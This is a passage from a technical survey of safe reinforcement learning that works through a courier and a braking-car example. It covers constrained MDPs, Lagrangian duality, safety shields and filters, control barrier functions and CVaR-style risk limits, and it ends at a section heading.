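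Capping expected cost conflicts with Bellman's principle of optimality, according to which the rest of an optimal plan is optimal from whatever state the agent has reached. *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) reports that when expected frequencies are limited, the only optimal policy can violate the principle. The conflict does not arise if the limit must hold on every run rather than on average.

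Little randomisation is needed, however. A linear program with an optimal solution has one at a corner of its feasible region, and a corner has at most as many positive variables as the program has constraints, not counting x ≥ 0. Without cost limits, there is one constraint per state. If the agent might start in any state, each state has at least one positive variable, so each has exactly one and the policy is deterministic. Each cost limit adds a constraint, so one more variable can be positive and the policy can use one more action in some state.

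Feinberg and Shwartz proved in considerable generality, in *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* (1996), that if a problem with M constraints has a feasible policy, some optimal policy uses at most M more actions than a deterministic one. A system with 10,000 states and three limits therefore needs to randomise in at most three states, though it could do so every time it returns to them. They also proved that there is an optimal policy that stops randomising after some step and then follows a fixed deterministic rule.

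Randomness in the environment can sometimes replace randomness in the policy. *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018) shows that a deterministic optimal policy exists when the starting distribution and the transitions are atomless, which means that no single state has a positive probability. If the courier's state included the morning temperature, measured on a continuous scale, the courier could take the fast route whenever the temperature was below the 44.4th percentile of its distribution. This policy would be deterministic and could be repeated exactly, but it is hard to see why a customer should find the temperature a better reason for choosing a route than a coin flip.

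### The difficulty of finding a deterministic policy

A designer who rules out randomisation gives up some reward and also makes the problem computationally much harder. With one limit, the designer can easily check whether a feasible deterministic policy exists by minimising the cost as in an ordinary MDP and comparing the result with the limit. With two limits, the same check is NP-hard. Szepesvári explains why using the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which asks whether a route through a network can visit every point exactly once and return to its start.

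The points are states, the links between them are actions, and the agent gets a reward of 1 each time it leaves the starting point. A deterministic policy that returns there every m steps earns a discounted total of 1 + γᵐ + γ²ᵐ + … = 1/(1 − γᵐ). An upper and a lower limit can force this total to equal 1/(1 − γᴺ), where N is the number of points. A deterministic policy can meet both limits only by returning after exactly N steps, which requires visiting every point once. A randomised policy may reach the same total by mixing shorter and longer loops, so it need not follow a loop that visits every point once.

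These hardness results apply to exact solutions. McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, gave an approximation method for problems with one limit, resolving a question that had been open for nearly 25 years. The method reverses the problem by minimising cost while requiring a certain amount of reward. Each state includes the reward the agent must still earn, and with every action the agent also divides this required reward among the possible next states. Rounding the required rewards keeps the number of different values manageable. The resulting policy respects the limit, and its reward comes as close to that of the best deterministic policy as the designer wishes. The computing time grows polynomially with the size of the problem and the accuracy required.

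With two or more cost limits, even finding a feasible policy is NP-hard. McMahan (2025), in *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, therefore relaxes the limits slightly. For any fixed number of limits, the paper's polynomial-time algorithm finds a policy that earns at least as much reward as the best feasible one and exceeds each limit by at most ε. The algorithm adds a budget to the state, and the agent divides this budget among the possible next states. McMahan also proves that no polynomial-time method can give a better kind of guarantee unless P = NP.

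This compromise is less suited to safety because the policy may exceed each cost limit by up to ε, while its reward is not allowed to fall short. A designer can keep the policy within the original limits by lowering each one by ε in advance. However, the reward is then only guaranteed to match that of the best policy under the stricter limits, and sometimes no policy can meet them.

### The multiplier as a price

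A CMDP can also be solved through prices, and this connects it to the penalty view. For a single cost, the Lagrangian is

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ · (J_c(π) − d)

where λ ≥ 0 is the Lagrange multiplier. For any fixed λ, the policy that maximises L is the best policy for an ordinary MDP with reward r − λc. Let g(λ) be this maximum. It is never below the best reward within the limit, because a feasible policy has J_c(π) ≤ d and so loses nothing from the second term. The dual problem is to choose λ so that this upper bound is as low as possible.

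For the courier, g(λ) is the larger of 10 − 0.05λ (fast) and 6 + 0.04λ (slow):

| Price λ | Best route at that price | Upper bound g(λ) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Fast | 10 |
| 30 | Fast | 8.50 |
| 44.4 | Either | 7.78 |
| 60 | Slow | 8.40 |

The lowest bound, 7.78, equals the reward that the linear program found, so the difference between them, called the duality gap, is zero. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved that the gap is zero whenever rewards and costs are bounded and at least one policy stays strictly within every limit, even with continuous states and actions. The courier meets the second requirement, known as Slater's condition, because the slow route fails on only 1% of trips.

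The proof relies on the problem being convex in the visit frequencies, although it is not convex in the policy. If we mix the visit frequencies of two policies in any proportion, some third policy has exactly the mixed frequencies. The best achievable reward is therefore a concave function of the cost limit. For problems of this kind, concavity and Slater's condition together make the duality gap zero.

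The mixing argument fails if the policy must be deterministic. The courier's best fixed route earns 6, while the dual still gives 7.78, a gap of 1.78. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) shows with an example that a gap can also occur when the transition probabilities are uncertain and the limit has to hold in the worst case.

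For neural networks, Paternain and colleagues show that if a network can imitate every policy to within an error ε in its action probabilities, the duality gap is at most proportional to ε/(1 − γ). The bound also grows with the multipliers, so the same error matters more when the horizon is long or when meeting the limit sacrifices a lot of reward. They illustrate this in a grid world with two bridges, where the short path crosses an unsafe bridge that the agent must avoid with 99% probability. With a table of action probabilities, the agent learned to take the safe bridge. When they merged neighbouring cells, so that the policy had to treat them alike, the gap widened, and with very coarse cells the agent could not learn the task. They acknowledge that commonly used networks often output only the mean of a distribution, and sometimes its variance, and so do not satisfy the theorem's condition.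 Even when a good policy exists, training may not find it.

At the optimum, the multiplier measures how much reward the agent would gain per additional failure allowed. Raising the courier's limit from 0.05 to 0.06 lets it take the fast route on 55.6% of trips and increases its average reward from 7.78 to 8.22. The extra 0.01 failures per trip bring about 0.44 more reward, so an owner who sets the cap at 5% gives up 44.4 units of reward for each failure that a slightly looser cap would have allowed.

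The owner can use this price to check the cap. If a failure costs 30 in refunds and repairs, the cap is stricter than the owner's interests require, and if it costs 60, the cap is too loose. A defender of penalties could fairly object that this brings back the valuation the limit was supposed to avoid. But the owner sees the price after stating the limit, and can compare it with the harm without having to guess the price first.

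### Rare catastrophes and unexplained choices

The main objection is that a limit on average cost can permit rare disasters. Suppose the courier's cost measured damage, with 1 for a scrape and 1,000 for a wrecked vehicle, and the limit was 0.05 per trip. One scrape in 20 trips would meet the limit, and so would one wreck in 20,000. McMahan also raises the problem of unpredictability, using a hypothetical self-driving car that changes lanes at random or runs out of fuel. A limit on expected fuel use allows the car to run out. If the tank holds 10 litres and the car uses 10 on average, it may run out on half its trips.

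However, the designer chooses both the limit and the cost function, and a better choice can remove much of the problem. One option is to set the limit to zero. If costs are never negative, an expected cost of zero means that violations have probability zero, so a CMDP can express an absolute prohibition. A zero limit doesn't help the courier, because even the slow route sometimes fails. Another option is to raise the cost of the worst outcomes, so that a wreck counts as much more than 1,000 scrapes, though someone still has to decide how much more.

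McMahan solves the fuel problem more neatly by adding the total cost so far to the state and assigning a new cost of 1 at the end of any run whose total exceeds the budget. The expected value of this new cost is the probability of going over budget. With a limit of 0.01, the car runs out of fuel on at most one trip in a hundred, and the problem is still an ordinary CMDP. This constraint limits how often the total exceeds the budget but not by how much. Controlling the size of the excess requires a measure of the tail of the cost distribution.

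The larger state can make the problem harder to solve. If the cost is a count of failures up to ten, the number of states grows elevenfold, which is manageable, but if it is a finely measured quantity, the number of possible totals can grow exponentially with the length of the run. McMahan notes that among the common kinds of constraint, only limits on expected cost avoid NP-hardness, even when the policy may randomise. The reply to the objection is therefore correct, but it cannot always be combined with the claim that CMDPs are easy to solve.

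The defence seems stronger on unpredictability. An optimal policy needs few random choices, and in repeated tasks it may need none. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues keep adjusting the multiplier after training and let the policy respond to its current value. A courier that worked this way would raise the multiplier after every failure and lower it slightly after every success, taking the fast route whenever the multiplier was below 44.4. They prove that, under fairly standard conditions, such a system meets its requirements in the long run with probability one, and its average reward falls short of the optimum by at most an amount proportional to the step size of the adjustments. The owner could also explain each choice by pointing to the recent record.

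Even so, the limit applies only to the average risk across trips. A customer faces a 10% chance of failure when the courier takes the fast route, and the average is 5% only because the courier takes the slow route on other days. An owner who counts failures over a year may find this acceptable, but a customer who was promised a risk of at most 5% would not. The designer can also write this promise as a cost, by assigning a cost of 1 whenever the courier picks a route with a risk above 5% and setting the limit to zero. The courier then takes the slow route every time, for a reward of 6, and the cap on expected cost is equivalent to a list of permitted actions.

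## The view that only safe actions should be available

Setting a limit of zero on a suitable cost bans some actions outright. Some researchers from control engineering and formal verification start from such bans. They argue that allowing some failures makes no sense when even one, such as a car hitting a pedestrian, is unacceptable. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) requires the probability of failure to be exactly zero, both during and after training.

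Penalties and caps alone can't meet the demand for safety during training, because even an agent with a carefully shaped reward learns from its violations, as Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues point out in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (2018). Those who hold this view therefore remove unsafe actions before the agent can try them, and the agent learns from the reward which of the remaining actions to choose.

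### Controlled-invariant sets

Let the failure set F contain every state that must never occur. Oh and colleagues let the agent maximise expected discounted reward as usual, subject to

Pr(sₜ is outside F at every step t) = 1

To see which actions satisfy this, take a set Ω of states, none of them in F. Ω is controlled-invariant if every state in it has at least one action whose possible next states all lie in Ω. An agent that starts in Ω and keeps choosing such actions never leaves. Two controlled-invariant sets together form another one, so there is a largest, Ω*, and it contains every state from which some policy can avoid failure for good. The safe action set of a state s in Ω* is then

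A_safe(s) = { a : every possible next state after a lies in Ω* }

A policy that starts in Ω* and always chooses from these sets satisfies the constraint. The definition depends on which next states are possible but not on how likely they are, so even a one-in-a-million chance of leaving Ω* excludes an action. Reward is still averaged over outcomes according to their probability. Oh and colleagues regard this combination of worst-case safety and average-case reward as an advantage.

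A car approaching a wall shows why the definition covers more than the next step. Suppose the car is 45 metres away, travelling at 20 metres per second, and its brakes can slow it by at most 5 metres per second every second. The agent picks a braking level every half second. At speed v, the car needs v²/10 metres to stop, which is 40 metres at the start.

| Braking (m/s²) | Distance left after half a second (m) | Speed (m/s) | Distance needed to stop (m) | Margin (m) |
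|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.0 | 20.0 | 40.0 | −5.0 |
| 1 | 35.1 | 19.5 | 38.0 | −2.9 |
| 2.5 | 35.3 | 18.75 | 35.2 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 35.6 | 17.5 | 30.6 | 5.0 |

If the car coasts for half a second, it will hit the wall even if it then brakes fully. It would still be 35 metres away when it started braking, and would collide 2.6 seconds later at about 7 metres per second. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) describes this as the fundamental problem of safety-critical control, noting that actions which seem to violate nothing can still lead to states where catastrophe is unavoidable. Here Ω* consists of the states in which the distance left is at least v²/10, and the safe action set at the start is every braking level from 2.42 to 5.

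### Safe and verified-safe actions

Ω* is harder to calculate for most systems than for this car. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) therefore distinguishes the actions that are safe from those that a given check can confirm as safe. Let φ(s, a) be 1 if the check confirms action a in state s, and 0 otherwise. The verified safe set contains the actions with φ(s, a) = 1. A sound check may reject a safe action but never confirms an unsafe one, so the verified set lies inside the safe action set.

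The difference can be large. If the car's designer is unsure about the road surface and assumes braking of only 4.5, the check rejects every level below 4.24, although every level from 2.42 up is safe on a good road. If the designer assumes only 4, the calculated stopping distance is 50 metres, and the check cannot confirm that any level is safe.

The guarantee holds throughout an episode by induction. Suppose the check verifies an action only if every possible next state lies outside the failure set and has at least one verified action of its own. An agent that starts in a state with a verified action can take it, and the next state will also be outside the failure set and have a verified action. The same reasoning applies at each later step until the episode ends, except that the final state only has to lie outside the failure set. The argument does not depend on the reward, the learning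 algorithm or the quality of the policy, so it covers an untrained network on its first step.

The argument depends on the model used to check actions. Krasowski and colleagues require a model that covers everything the real system can do. The model may be much simpler than the real dynamics, provided that it errs by including too many outcomes. The agent must also know its state to within stated error bounds, so someone would also have to verify the vision system of a car that steers by camera. These methods do not apply if no such model exists.

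### Replacement, projection and masking

Krasowski and colleagues sort the ways of holding an agent to its verified set into three kinds. Action replacement lets the agent propose any action a and then carries out

a if φ(s, a) = 1, and otherwise ψ(s)

where ψ(s) is some verified action. It can be a random choice from the verified set or the output of a failsafe controller, a simple rule that always returns a verified action. If the car's agent proposes to coast, a failsafe controller brakes at 5. Replacement needs only one verified action per state, so it can work even when there is no time to calculate the whole set.

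Action projection makes the smallest correction that passes the check. It carries out the action â that solves

minimise distance(a, â) subject to φ(s, â) = 1

For the coasting car, this gives braking of 2.42. The correction is gentle, but it uses up the whole margin, so the car must brake fully at every later step. Krasowski and colleagues saw the same effect in their experiments, where projecting onto the border of the verified set often left a much smaller set at the next step. They also found that small numerical errors could leave the optimisation problem without a solution. Projection also needs a measure of distance, and there may be no sensible one for actions such as "left", "right" and "wait".

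Action masking prevents the agent from proposing an unverified action in the first place. With a finite list of actions, the mask sets the probability of each unverified action to zero and rescales the others:

π_m(a | s) = φ(s, a) · π(a | s) / Σ π(a′ | s)

where the sum runs over the verified actions. If the agent would coast with probability 0.5, brake at 2.5 with probability 0.3 and brake at 5 with probability 0.2, the mask changes these to 0, 0.6 and 0.4. In Q-learning, the update must also take its maximum over only the verified actions of the next state, because the agent will never take the others.

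Masking requires checking every action, which is easy when there are only a few. For continuous actions, Krasowski and colleagues shrink the full range to fit the verified range. If actions run from −1 to 1 and the verified ones from −0.5 to 0.5, the mask halves every action, including those that were already safe. Their formula works only when both ranges are boxes with the same centre. In their benchmark, all three mechanisms kept the agent safe, as expected from the induction argument.

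Oh and colleagues call a safety filter perfect if it always returns an action from A_safe(s) and changes an action only when that action is outside the set. The car's projection onto levels from 2.42 to 5 is a perfect filter. A check that assumes weaker brakes than the car has is not perfect, because it also changes some actions that are already safe.

### Shields built from a finite model

When there are finitely many states, a program can find Ω* by elimination. It starts with a list of all states outside the failure set and repeatedly deletes any state in which every action might lead off the list. When no more states can be deleted, those that remain form Ω*, and the safe actions in each are the ones that cannot lead off the list. This requires knowing which transitions are possible, but not their probabilities.

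*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) brought this kind of construction to reinforcement learning. The designer writes the safety rule in temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events, such as "never open both valves at once". An algorithm combines the rule with a simplified model of the environment to produce a shield, a filter that keeps the agent from breaking the rule. The shield depends on the rule, the model, and the inputs and outputs it observes, so the same shield works with any learning algorithm. According to the paper, the main downside is that the method needs a model of which actions are unsafe.

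A shield can be placed before or after the agent. *It's Time to Play Safe* (2020) extends shields to rules that involve exact timing and states what each position guarantees. A shield placed before the agent offers it every safe action and no others. One placed after the agent corrects only actions that would endanger safe behaviour. In both cases, the guarantee holds completely for the model. However, Krasowski and colleagues report that the original construction suits only small, discrete state spaces.

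Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, observe that when a shield intervenes as little as possible, a robot may repeatedly approach the edge of its safe region and be turned back, so that it oscillates there or never finishes its task. Their shield checks whether the agent's policy will stay safe for several steps. If not, it simulates those steps with the shield switched on, updates the action values for nearby states, and chooses a better route among the safe ones. This helps the agent make progress, but the safety guarantee still comes from the ordinary shield, which makes the final check.

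### Reachability analysis

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis does for continuous systems what elimination does for finite ones. It works backwards from the failure set to find every state from which failure is unavoidable. The designer has to supply the dynamics and, if there are disturbances such as wind, a bound on their size. The result is close to Ω*, even when the disturbance is always the worst that the bound allows.

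The calculation runs on a grid over the state space, so the computation required grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. With 100 points per dimension, a system with four dimensions needs 10⁸ grid points and one with twelve needs 10²⁴. Krasowski and colleagues put the practical limit at four dimensions, and Oh and colleagues put it at six. Set-based reachability, a variant that needs less computation, encloses all the states the system could reach in simple shapes and checks that these shapes contain no failure states. The computation it requires usually grows only polynomially, but it can't represent every shape of safe set.

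Another way around the limit is to train a neural network to estimate which states are safe. Oh and colleagues did this for a simulated car with more than 40 observation dimensions, and used the network in two filters. The first relied on the network's estimate of whether the car was safe. The second simulated the proposed action followed by a learned fallback policy, and accepted the action only if the car came safely to a stop. In two tasks, with five training runs each, the second filter allowed no violations. The first allowed some, though fewer than methods without a filter.

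Both filters relied on learned components. In the second, errors in the fallback policy could cause needless interventions but not a crash, because the filter checked the whole manoeuvre before accepting an action. That protection depends on accurate prediction, which is much easier in a simulated benchmark than on a road.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function h is positive inside the safe region and negative outside it. With a suitable h, the filter only has to look one step ahead. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, give the condition in discrete time as

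h(s′) − h(s) ≥ −α(h(s))

where s′ is the next state. The function α is increasing, with α(0) = 0 and α(r) ≤ r. If h(s) is not negative, then h(s′) ≥ h(s) − α(h(s)) ≥ 0, so the system stays in the safe region. The filter carries out the action closest to the proposed one that satisfies the condition.

For the car, h can be the margin, which is the distance left minus v²/10 and starts at 5 metres. With α(r) = r, the car may use all of the margin in one step, and the filter allows braking of 2.42 or more. With α(r) = r/2, the car may use at most half of the margin, so it has to brake at 3.69 or more. The second function makes the car brake earlier and keeps it away from the border, but it excludes some safe actions.

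The designer must know the dynamics and find a valid h, and finding h is the difficult part. Distance to the wall does not work as h, because it lets the car coast until no available braking can satisfy the condition. Krasowski and colleagues add that moving obstacles make the search harder. A valid h guarantees that the system never leaves the region where h ≥ 0, but that region is generally smaller than Ω*. Each step requires little computation, which is the main attraction for robots that have to act many times a second. In continuous time, if the control enters the dynamics linearly, the filter has to solve only a quadratic program, a standard problem with fast solvers.

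### Filters with a backup plan

A predictive safety filter avoids computing a large safe set in advance. In the form that Schoellig and colleagues give, it plans T steps ahead with a model f and solves

minimise ‖u₀ − u_proposed‖²

subject to:

- s_{k+1} = f(s_k, u_k) at each step
- no violation of the constraints on the way
- s_T in a terminal safe set

The terminal set can be small and simple, such as "standing still short of the wall", as long as a known controller can keep the system there. The filter executes only u₀ and plans again at the next step. If it then finds no solution, it can follow the rest of the previous plan, which still ends in the terminal set. So the induction argument applies, because the previous plan provides a safe action.

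The designer needs a model that is accurate over the whole plan, and the computer must solve the planning problem before each action. This is manageable with linear dynamics but harder with nonlinear ones. Some versions handle bounded disturbances by tightening the constraints so that the plan works in the worst case. Others handle random disturbances, but their guarantee usually holds only with a stated probability.

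Model predictive shielding reduces the computation by fixing the backup policy in advance. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) describes how the filter simulates the agent's policy for one update interval and then the backup policy. If the simulated run avoids failure and ends in the terminal set, the filter allows the agent's action. Otherwise it carries out the backup policy. With full braking as the backup, the car may not coast, but it may brake at 2.5 for half a second, because full braking afterwards stops it 0.2 metres short of the wall.

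Kim and colleagues point out that filters of this type can override an agent whose own plan is safe, because they check only whether the backup would work. Suppose the obstacle is a parked van and the agent is about to steer round it. Braking half a second from now may be too late to stop the car, so the filter brakes immediately and prevents a safe manoeuvre. A method called gatekeeper also considers switching to the backup later, and picks the latest switch that works. In this example, that may mean passing the van first and then braking. Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper lets the agent follow its own policy in every state where model predictive shielding does.

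### A safety layer learned from data

Dalal and colleagues tried to do without a hand-built model. They consider physical quantities such as the temperature in a data centre, each of which must stay below a limit C. A neural network g looks at the current state and predicts how strongly each part of the action affects the quantity:

c(s′) ≈ c(s) + g(s) · a

This is linear in the action, so the projection has an exact solution. If μ is the action that the policy proposes and only one limit is at stake, the layer calculates

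λ = max(0, (g · μ + c − C) / (g · g)) and a = μ − λg

Suppose the temperature is 26 degrees, the limit is 27, and slowing the fans by one unit adds half a degree. If the agent proposes slowing them by 4 units, the model predicts 28 degrees. The formula gives λ = 4, and the layer reduces the action to 2 units, for a predicted 27 degrees. The calculation takes three lines of code and very little computing time, which helped make this an influential early method for deep reinforcement learning.

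In their simulated tasks, the agent violated no constraints during reinforcement learning. But they first trained the network g on 1,000 episodes of random actions per task, each of which ended if the agent violated a constraint. The count of zero violations therefore excludes this earlier stage, when the agent had no protection. In practice, the designer would need to train g on existing records instead of random trials.

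The method also gives no formal guarantee beyond the accuracy of its one-step prediction. Dalal and colleagues assume that one or a few corrected actions are enough to prevent a violation, and that the designer sets limits with some slack for inertia. At 20 metres per second, the braking car would need 40 metres of slack. If the limit applied only to distance and had less slack, the layer would let the car coast past the point where it could still stop.

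### Controllers as actions

A designer can also choose the actions so that none of them is unsafe. Tsai, Zahed and colleagues (2026), in *Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes*, apply this idea to a simulated quadcopter that has to hover in place. Their agent does not set the thrust directly. It picks from a finite list of feedback controllers, which differ in how strongly they correct errors in position and attitude. If X is the safe region and F(x, a) the next state, the list A has to satisfy

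F(x, a) is in X for every x in X and every a in A

Any sequence of choices then keeps the quadcopter in X, so the agent can explore without a filter, and every policy it could learn is safe. The designer must know the dynamics and a region that all the controllers preserve.

An agent that switches between controllers needs one region that all of them preserve. Tsai and colleagues prove that each controller is stable and has its own invariant region, provided that the reference path is smooth enough. But their construction uses a different function for each controller, so the regions may differ. The stability of each controller separately does not ensure a shared region, and switching between stable controllers can even make a system unstable. All the policies they evaluated stayed safe in simulation, but their proof does not establish the shared region that the general claim needs.

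### The courier and a tolerated risk

A threshold of 0.05 on the risk of each action leaves the courier with only the slow route. The result is the same when the owner promises every customer a risk of at most 5%.

However, a threshold on the risk of each action does not limit the risk of a sequence of actions. An agent that takes 20 actions, each with an independent 5% risk of failure, has a 64% chance of failing at least once. Even on the slow route, the courier has a 63% chance of failing at least once in a hundred trips.

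With a threshold of zero, the courier has no permitted route, since even the slow one sometimes fails. In Oh and colleagues' terms, either action can lead directly to the failure state, so the start lies outside Ω*. The owner could add the action of staying at home, which never fails but earns nothing. Krasowski and colleagues warn of this outcome with the example of a car that stands at the side of the road forever because its safety check is too conservative.

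A defender of the view can reply that the owner should state the conditions under which the courier operates. If ice causes every failure on the slow route, the owner can keep the courier at home in freezing weather, and the route has a failure probability of zero on all other days. Engineers similarly assume that wind stays below a certain speed. In driving and robotics, they often settle for "legal safety", which leaves out collisions that other people cause. These are reasonable ways to divide responsibility, but the probability of zero applies to a model that excludes some real causes of harm, so its practical value depends on how often the excluded events occur.

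Probabilistic shielding keeps the idea of a filter but allows a stated risk. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, start from β(s), the lowest probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from s that any policy can achieve. It is 1 in unsafe states, and elsewhere it satisfies

β(s) = min over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · β(s′)

Their method adds a safety level q to each state, which is the risk the agent may still take from there. This level starts at the overall limit p. With each action, the agent also assigns a level to every possible next state, much as McMahan's agents divide a budget. The average of these levels, weighted by the transition probabilities, may not exceed q, and no state may receive less than its β. The agent can therefore take more risk in one branch if it takes less in another.

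Every memoryless policy in this enlarged problem keeps the probability of failure at or below p, so the guarantee holds throughout training. The designer must know the transition probabilities of the safety-relevant part of the system. A program must also calculate β from above, because the usual iteration approaches it from below and would understate the risk. In a Pac-Man game with more than 100,000 states and a 1% limit, the shielded agent stayed within the limit during training and testing.

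With p = 0.05, the courier's shield permits the same mixtures of routes as the CMDP and has the same best reward, 7.78, but it also enforces the limit while the agent is learning. No shield exists for p below 0.01, because β(start) = 0.01.

### When no action is safe

An agent can reach a state without safe actions even if its filter is correct for the model. A disturbance may be stronger than the designer assumed, or the agent may start in a bad position. Replacement then has no safe action to return, projection has no solution, and the formula for masking divides by zero. Krasowski and colleagues recommend using a failsafe controller or the rest of an earlier plan when the optimisation fails. This works if a safe action exists that the filter has not found, but not if every action ends in a collision, as it does for a car 35 metres from the wall at 20 metres per second.

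The strict definition treats all those collisions alike, but some are more harmful than others. If the car brakes fully, it hits the wall at 7 metres per second, with an eighth of the energy it would have if it coasted. *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives the agent two objectives. Where the agent can avoid violations, it maximises reward subject to safety, and elsewhere it minimises the worst harm that will occur.

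They train a single filter for both cases. A network Q predicts the worst future harm of each action, with positive values for violations. The filter learns to choose an action a that makes

‖a − a_proposed‖² + λ · max(0, Q(s, a) + δ)

small, where δ is a safety margin. If some actions pass the test and λ is large, the result is close to an ordinary projection. If none passes, the second term dominates and the filter moves towards the action with the least predicted harm. The designer does not have to write a separate recovery controller.

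Zhang and colleagues tested this on a humanoid robot with 29 joints that had to keep clear of a person. In a simulated walking task, the robot stayed safe 99.95% of the time and kept 97% of the reward it earned without a filter. It regained its balance after a light push, and when a strong push made it fall, it fell away from the person. They state that the learned estimate is not a formal certificate, so the method loses the guarantee of zero failures. The designer must also rank failures by harm, because a list of forbidden states does not distinguish a fall onto the floor from a fall onto a person.

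## The view that rare bad outcomes should be limited

A designer who cannot rule out failure can still try to limit how bad the worst runs are. A cap on expected cost does not do this, as the example of scrapes and wrecks showed, and the problem can arise even when all failures are equally bad. Suppose the courier works in blocks of a hundred trips and takes the fast route with probability 4/9. It can choose a route at random before every trip, or choose once and keep to that route for the whole block. Either way it earns 7.78 per trip and fails five times per block on average, so both methods satisfy the same caps on expected cost. But in the worst 5% of blocks, the courier fails about 10 times on average if it chooses before every trip and about 15 times if it chooses once per block.

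*Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives a starker example, in which a policy has a cost of 0 in 90 runs out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its average cost is 10, which is within the budget of 25 per run.

### Chance constraints, value at risk and CVaR

Let C be the total cost of a run, which varies from run to run even under a fixed policy. A chance constraint, like McMahan's limit on running out of fuel, caps how often C reaches some threshold m:

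Pr(C ≥ m) ≤ δ

Value at risk (VaR) starts from a share of runs α, such as the worst 5%, and gives the cost that the remaining runs stay within:

VaR_α(C) = min { z : Pr(C ≤ z) ≥ 1 − α }

Chance constraints and value-at-risk (VaR) constraints suit problems with a clear failure state, such as a collision, where the size of the excess does not matter. However, the VaR of a combined risk can exceed the sum of the separate VaRs. If two independent trips each have a 4% chance of failure, and each failure counts as a loss of 1, then each trip has a VaR of 0 at the 5% level. Together they have a 7.8% chance of at least one failure, so their combined VaR is 1.

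Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost in the worst share α of runs. Rockafellar and Uryasev showed in 2000 that it equals

CVaR_α(C) = min over ν of { ν + (1/α) · E[ max(0, C − ν) ] }

The minimum occurs when ν is the VaR, and the second term then adds the average overshoot among the worst runs. Any other ν gives an upper bound, which is useful when only the overshoot above some fixed budget is known. With α = 1, CVaR is the ordinary average, and as α shrinks it approaches the worst case. Some papers write 0.95 for what is 0.05 here.

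### The courier's worst trips

For a cost of 0 or 1, CVaR is the failure probability divided by α, up to a maximum of 1. With α = 0.05, the courier's options for a single trip are:

| Policy | Average reward | Probability of failure | VaR | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always fast | 10 | 0.10 | 1 | 1 |
| Fast on 4 trips in 9 | 7.78 | 0.05 | 0 | 1 |
| Fast on 1 trip in 9 | 6.44 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.4 |
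| Always slow | 6 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.2 |

The mixture that exactly meets the average cap fails on all of its worst 5% of trips. A CVaR limit of 0.4 allows a failure probability of 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02, so the courier can take the fast route on one trip in nine and earns about 6.44.

The owner could have gotten the same policy by lowering the cap on the average cost to 0.02. When the cost is always 0 or 1, a CVaR limit below 1 is equivalent to a stricter cap on the failure rate. The two kinds of limit are no longer equivalent when failures differ in size or when one run can contain several failures, as in the blocks of a hundred trips.

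### Learning from the worst runs

Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, turned the CVaR formula into a learning rule. Their algorithm runs the current policy many times and then makes three adjustments:

- It raises ν if more than a share α of the runs cost at least ν, and lowers it if fewer do, so that ν tracks the VaR.
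- It changes the policy to improve the main objective, and makes runs that cost more than ν less likely, in proportion to their excess and to λ/α.
- It raises the multiplier λ if the estimated CVaR is above the limit and lowers it otherwise.

The step sizes make ν change fastest and λ slowest, so each quantity can be adjusted as if the slower ones were nearly fixed. Chow and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the process converges to a locally optimal policy. A chance constraint needs no ν, and λ is adjusted according to the share of runs over the threshold.

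Chow and colleagues tested this on a buyer who has 20 steps to purchase an item. At each step the price doubles with probability 0.65 and otherwise halves, and waiting costs a little. The average total cost in the worst 5% of runs had to be at most 3. Without this limit, the learned policy cost 1.18 on average and 4.46 in the worst 5%. With it, both figures were 2.00, so the buyer paid 70% more on average and stayed further below the limit than necessary. They attributed this to a local optimum. A version that learned after every step did better, costing 1.34 on average and 2.21 in the worst 5%.

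A chance constraint limits how often the cost exceeds a threshold, but not by how much. In the same experiment, one policy trained to keep the cost below 3 in 95% of runs had a VaR of 2.30, as required. The average cost in its worst 5% of runs was still 4.01.

Deep reinforcement learning methods often replace the usual estimate of expected future cost with an estimate of its whole distribution. Once a network supplies that distribution, a CVaR limit is simple to express, as *Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out. A common choice is to have the network output several quantiles. For the quantile at level τ, training minimises

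|τ − 1{δ < 0}| · |δ|

where δ is the observed cost minus the predicted one, and 1{δ < 0} is 1 if the prediction was too high and 0 otherwise. At τ = 0.95, an underestimate counts 19 times as much as an equally large overestimate, so the prediction settles where about 5% of outcomes lie above it. The observed cost is usually the cost of one step plus a quantile predicted for the next state. Averaging the highest quantiles then gives an estimate of CVaR.

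An alternative that takes less computation is to assume a bell curve, as *Worst Cases Policy Gradients* (2019) does, because its CVaR can be calculated directly from the mean and standard deviation. The assumption can be badly wrong for rare failures. Tetteh and Fleming's policy with costs of 0 and 100 has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 30. The worst tenth of a bell curve with those values averages 63, but the worst tenth of the policy's actual costs averages 100.

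Quantile estimates can fail too. In *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026), an optimiser that adds noise during training made the cost quantiles unstable, which led to inaccurate CVaR estimates and constraint violations, so the method trains its cost network with a standard optimiser.

These networks predict the discounted cost still to come from a given state and action, whereas the designer usually cares about the undiscounted total cost of the whole run. Better training cannot remove this mismatch. To limit that total, the agent has to know how much cost it has already incurred.

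### Putting the remaining budget in the state

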